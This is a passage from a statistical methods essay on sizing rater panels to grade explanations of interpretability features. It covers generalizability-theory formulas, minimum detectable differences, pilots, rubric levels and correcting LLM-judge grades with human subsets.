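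Mismatched explanations would be an easy control to add for human graders too. If He and colleagues' annotators had received some explanations of the wrong features, they should have scored about 25 out of 50 on those. A higher score would have meant that they could find the answer from the passages alone. Paulo and Belrose's test could have a similar problem. The software marks random tokens in the passage that doesn't belong, so a grader might pick it out because its marks look arbitrary, without understanding the feature.

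The crowd study is less exposed to this problem. Its workers only say what a picture shows, so a clue about the neuron's activation would not help them.

### When prediction can replace a panel

Prediction is the better choice when the claim is about which inputs activate a feature and the graders can recognize those inputs. Almost anyone can recognize a lizard, but few people could label examples for an explanation from He and colleagues that describes PHP code for checking passwords with bcrypt. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their crowd workers, who are not experts, might favor simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. When three of the researchers labeled pictures from the ten-neuron test themselves, their kappa was 0.774, about twice the workers' 0.395. A small expert panel can therefore be useful for prediction tasks too.

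An explanation that is also supposed to describe what a feature does to the network's output needs to be tested on outputs as well as inputs. He et al. scored explanations on both at several depths of Gemma-2-9B. Between 70 and 90 percent of the way through the network, the input score stayed above 80 percent while the output score fell to its lowest point. They also found that choosing the most strongly activating explanation from ten candidates instead of two made the explainer worse at describing outputs. A team that selects explanations only by how well they predict inputs could likewise end up with worse descriptions of outputs without noticing.

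Predictions about outputs can also have correct answers. He and colleagues had a judge model try to recognize text written with the feature amplified, and people could take the same test. But amplifying a feature far beyond its normal level shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary text. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that can run such experiments while it writes an explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced both the explanations and the evaluations in that project, so any misunderstanding of a feature could affect both.

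Testing a causal role requires a more specific experiment. To check that the "John" neuron helps a network answer questions about John the Ripper, researchers would have to switch the neuron off on those questions and see whether the answers change. Graders could use the explanation to predict the result, and the experiment would show whether they were right. Someone still has to decide which experiment would properly test the explanation, and Khan and colleagues' two graduate students agreed poorly on that.

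## How many raters, features and levels a claim needs

The number of raters and features a panel needs depends on the claim its grades have to support. Researchers can calculate that number with the D-study formulas if they know the variances, but no published study appears to report them for people grading explanations of features. Anyone planning such a panel has to assume the variances or take them from other kinds of grading, and that choice can change the number of raters needed from two to 57.

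### Grading individual explanations

Suppose a team wants the average grade of each explanation to have a reliability of 0.8. It could borrow its numbers from the essay audit. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences between essays made up about 60 percent of the variance in grades, judges' severity 17 percent, disagreement about particular essays and topics 15 percent, and variation between repeats 8 percent. If J raters each grade every explanation once, these borrowed shares give

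generalizability = 60 / (60 + 23/J)

dependability = 60 / (60 + 40/J).

Two raters reach 0.84 for ranking the explanations but only 0.75 for absolute levels. A third rater raises the second figure to 0.82.

The nine-grader study implied 57 raters for the same target, mostly because its graded items differed less. Conversations accounted for less than 7 percent of the variance in that study, while essays accounted for 60 percent in the audit. A team's explanations could easily be more alike than the audit's essays. If the standard deviation of their true quality were half that of the essays and the errors stayed the same, the 60 in the formulas would become 15, and the team would need seven raters for ranking and 11 for absolute levels.

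The audit's shares also come from LLM judges, which may be more or less reliable than people. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, human raters were more reliable than AI raters in designs of the same size.

Two other studies of human raters, however, suggest that panels need to be larger. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models summarize the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three Bangla speakers graded every summary from 1 to 5. A single grade had a reliability of 0.116 for absolute levels. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) covers people's ratings of the written reasons behind forecasts, which are closer to explanations of features than emoji summaries are. Raters used a five-point scale, and the average correlation was 0.33 among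 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same texts.

| Source of the numbers | Raters for ranking | Raters for absolute levels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges grading essays | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with half the spread in quality | 7 | 11 |
| People grading reasons for forecasts | 9 | not reported |
| People grading emoji summaries | about 20 | 31 |
| People grading conversations about a network | not reported | 57 |

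Three experts are therefore a reasonable panel for individual explanations only if the explanations differ widely in quality or the experts agree unusually well.

### Comparing two explanation methods

A comparison of methods is less demanding, because errors about single explanations partly cancel out. Suppose each rater grades explanations from methods A and B for the same features, on a scale from 1 to 5. Assume a variance of 0.50 for method-by-feature effects, 0.04 for method-by-rater effects and 0.40 for everything left over. The 0.04 means that a rater's personal leaning for or against a method is typically about 0.2 points. With three raters and 30 features,

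relative error = 0.50/30 + 0.04/3 + 0.40/(30 × 3) = 0.034

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.034) = 0.51 points.

The emoji study can be used to check these assumptions, with emoji systems standing in for methods and sentences for features. The mean square for the system-by-rater interaction was 20.25, and the leftover mean square, which is also the leftover variance, was 0.64. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 290 sentences gives a system-by-rater variance of 0.07. The published shares imply a system-by-sentence variance of about 0.09. The next table also uses Anand's variances for LLM judges on MT-Bench, converted from a scale of 0 to 5.

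| Raters | Features | Grades in total | Assumed variances | Borrowed from people grading emojis | Borrowed from LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 180 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 60 | 600 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,800 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,800 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Under the assumed variances, three raters with 300 features do better than ten raters with 30, though they give three times as many grades. Under the variances from the emoji study, ten raters with 30 features do clearly better. A team that doesn't know which variances are more accurate can choose a design that does fairly well under both, such as five raters with 60 features.

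Sadab and Sakhawat's own study had plenty of items but few raters. With three raters and all 290 sentences, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.43 points, which is larger than the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst of the eight systems. Yet 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly under the usual paired test, which ignores differences between raters. None did under a test that treated the raters as a sample from a larger population. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases.

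The raters' attitudes to length explain part of this. One gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, while another did not score longer summaries any higher. If raters of feature explanations differ in the same way, a method that produces long explanations could win or lose a comparison depending on who is on the panel.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would bring the generalizability coefficient to 0.8. That number depends on the true variance between systems, and the standard estimate of this variance from the study's mean squares is slightly below zero. Analysts normally replace a negative estimate with zero, in which case no panel would be large enough to reach 0.8. The minimum detectable difference avoids this problem.

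### Estimating the share of interpretable features

Now suppose that three raters each judge the same 100 randomly chosen features and pass 80 percent of them on average. The usual margin of error counts only the luck of which features are in the sample:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.08, or ±8 percentage points.

If raters' pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is an assumption, then the average of three raters has an error of its own:

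1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.10²/3) = 0.14, or ±14 points.

Raising the number of features to 1,000 would reduce the margin only to about ±12 points. Using ten raters and 100 features would reduce it to ±10 points with a third as many grades.

The 10-point figure may be too low. The three emoji raters' average grades were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. If grades roughly follow a bell curve and the pass mark is set so that 80 percent pass, differences in severity this large would give the raters' pass rates a standard deviation of about 18 points. The margin would then be ±22 points.

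All these margins are calculated as if the spread between raters were known. If the team estimates the 10-point spread from its own three raters, the margin needs a larger multiplier than 1.96, taken from the t distribution. A standard approximation gives about 2.7, which makes the margin roughly ±19 points.

### Three raters cannot measure their own spread

A t correction is necessary because three pass rates contain very little information about how much raters vary. Once the average is fixed, only two of the three can still change freely, so the variance estimate has two degrees of freedom. If severity follows a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the variance runs from

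2/7.38 = 0.27 to 2/0.0506 = 39.5

times the estimate, where 7.38 and 0.0506 are the limits of the matching chi-squared distribution. For an estimated standard deviation of 10 points, the interval runs from 5 to 63 points. The upper end isn't even possible, because percentages can't have a standard deviation above 50 points.

Grading more features makes each rater's pass rate more precise, but the panel still has only three pass rates. In *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, Mondal, Cassese and colleagues (2025) calculated how many items a study needs to show that reliability for absolute levels exceeds a chosen minimum. When the variance between raters was at least half the error variance, two or three raters never reached 80 percent power in their scenarios, even with 1,000 items. The essay audit's ratio of rater variance to error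 variance, 17 to 23, is also above one half.

Adding raters reduces the number of items needed to show that reliability exceeds a minimum. If the true reliability is 0.9, the required minimum is 0.6, and the rater and error variances are equal, a panel of five needs about 20 items and a panel of ten needs only seven or eight. Estimating reliability precisely is harder. At a true reliability of 0.7, with rater variance at least as large as error variance, none of the methods compared in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* gave a confidence interval narrower than 0.2, even with eight raters and 100 items, the largest design tested.

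Comparisons of two methods by three raters suffer from the same shortage, because the method-by-rater variance also has only two degrees of freedom. The minimum detectable difference of 0.34 points for three raters and 300 features holds only if this variance is 0.04. If the variance has to be estimated from the three raters alone, the multiplier could be as high as 4.3 instead of 1.96, and the minimum detectable difference could reach 0.76.

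### Pilots and ranges

Researchers can estimate the variances by running a pilot, which is a small version of the study. Sadab and Sakhawat recommend that every rater grade every item in the pilot, as does Messing. In Messing's simulations, the estimated variances correctly showed which design change would help most every time under the default settings, and a small sample led to the same general advice as one eight times as large.

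Those pilots concerned LLM judges, and a human pilot may be less informative. Suppose five people grade two methods' explanations of 20 features, and the estimates match the assumptions above. The pilot would measure the method-by-feature and leftover variances reasonably well. But the 95 percent interval for the method-by-rater variance would run from almost 0 to about 0.5, so the minimum detectable difference for three raters and 30 features could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

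Including more methods in the pilot narrows the interval for the system-by-rater variance. With eight systems, the emoji study estimates this variance at 0.07, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.17. The estimate still comes from only three raters of similar age and education, and Sadab and Sakhawat warn that it is imprecise.

Researchers can also repeat the pilot analysis, leaving out a different rater each time. When Messing did this for the three judges in a safety test, the share of variance related to judges stayed between 68 and 83 percent, compared with 73 percent for the full panel, so the result didn't depend on one unusual judge. But in the emoji study, the same check moved one system from first place to last.

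The pilot should resemble the main study, because one faulty condition can dominate the estimates. Messing tested several wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice test and found that wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance. Another wording omitted the request to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70 percent. In a human pilot, one rater who misunderstood the rubric could have a similar effect.

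When a pilot is too expensive, or too small to estimate the variances well, a team can repeat its design calculation with a low, middle and high value for each uncertain variance. If the planned panel is adequate only with the low values, the team should add raters or narrow its claim.

### How rubric levels enter the calculation

The number of levels changes the variances, though it doesn't appear in the formulas, so a pilot should use the same rubric as the main study. Researchers who borrow variances from another scale have to multiply them by the square of the ratio of the new range to the old one. For example, the variances for LLM judges in the table above come from a scale whose endpoints are five points apart, so they must be multiplied by (4/5)² = 0.64 for a scale whose endpoints are four points apart. This adjusts for the difference in range but not for the number of levels.

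Coarse scales weaken claims about single items more than other claims. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, merging levels after grading lowered agreement between the raters.

| Levels | Average correlation between two raters | Raters for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 23 |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because raters might have been more consistent if they had been given only two options from the start. Still, a team that wants to rank individual explanations should probably avoid a plain "Yes" or "No".

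Coarse levels matter much less when comparing methods. Using three levels instead of five over the same range would add roughly 0.25 to the leftover variance through rounding. With three raters and 30 features, the formula divides this added variance by 90, so the minimum detectable difference rises only from 0.51 to 0.53 points.

### Combining a few human grades with many LLM grades

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes how to use human grades to correct an LLM judge rather than only to validate it. The LLM grades every item, and a person grades a random subset. In its simplest form, the method takes the LLM's average grade over all items and adds the average difference on the subset, calculated as the human grade minus the LLM grade.

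Suppose an LLM passes 80 percent of 1,000 explanations. On 100 of them, chosen at random, it passes 78 and a person passes 70. The person was 8 points stricter, so they would pass an estimated 72 percent of all 1,000. Because the subset is random, this estimate is sound even if the LLM is a poor judge, though a better LLM makes it more precise.

Let T be the number of human grades that would be enough without an LLM, N the number of items the LLM grades, and R² the squared correlation between human and LLM grades. The number of human grades needed is then

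n = N / [1 + (N/T − 1)/(1 − R²)].

With T = 200 and R² = 0.70, a study with 2,000 LLM grades needs 65 human grades. With 100 human grades, 400 LLM grades are enough. Adding LLM grades can never reduce the number of human grades needed below T × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

Kim also shows how to assign more human grades to the kinds of items that the LLM judges poorly. In an example with 500 items of each of two kinds, R² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. The best allocation uses 33 human grades for the first kind and 61 for the second, 94 in total. Splitting them evenly would take about 101, so the saving is small. For feature explanations, the two kinds might be descriptions of inputs and descriptions of outputs.

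R² has to be estimated from earlier data, and a small pilot can estimate it badly. If 30 explanations give an R² of 0.4, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.65. With 2,000 LLM grades and T = 200, 125 human grades would be needed if R² is 0.4, but the number ranges from 75 to 178 over the interval.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses a rearranged version of the same formula and adds practical limits from simulations. Researchers should aim for at least 30 human grades for each method and never use fewer than 15. The LLM is worth including if R² is at least 0.4, where it increases the effective number of human grades by about half, but not if R² is below 0.2. Researchers should adjust the LLM's instructions on separate examples, because adjusting them on the subset would make the LLM look more accurate than it is. To compare two methods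 on the same features, people have to grade both methods' explanations of each feature in the subset.

Arawjo found that LLM grades need correction even when agreement is high. On rating scales, uncorrected grades were most likely to produce a false positive when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that an LLM judge with high agreement makes few random errors, so even a slight bias toward one method looks statistically significant.

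Kim's method treats one person's grades as the truth, so it ignores differences in how severely people grade. For the claim that 80 percent of features are interpretable, having an LLM with an R² of 0.4 grade 1,000 features would make the 100 human-graded features as informative as about 156. But with three raters whose pass rates vary by 10 points, the margin of error would shrink only from ±14 to ±13 points.

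LLM judges can't simply replace the missing human raters either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 language models with large groups of people in three tasks that required judging how sentences relate to each other. The 32 models together reproduced the spread of human answers about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers would. Adding more judges of the same kind would have helped very little, because their errors were strongly correlated. A team that enters J = 32 in the formulas would therefore greatly overestimate its precision.

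### What a panel study should report

Anand audited papers that compare AI systems using LLM judges. Only 46 to 67 percent reported any uncertainty, and fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. A study that uses a panel to grade explanations should report at least:

- who the raters were, how the researchers chose them, and which wider group of raters the result should hold for
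- how the researchers sampled the features, and which rater graded which explanations
- the rubric, and how often each rater used each level
- each rater's mean and standard deviation, or pass rate, before any correction
- the variance estimates with their intervals, or the individual grades so that others can calculate them
- a margin of error or minimum detectable difference that includes differences between raters
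- the source of every borrowed or assumed number, and how the result changes over a plausible range
- for LLM grades, the exact model and prompt, how the researchers chose the items for human grading, the value of R², and the correction they applied
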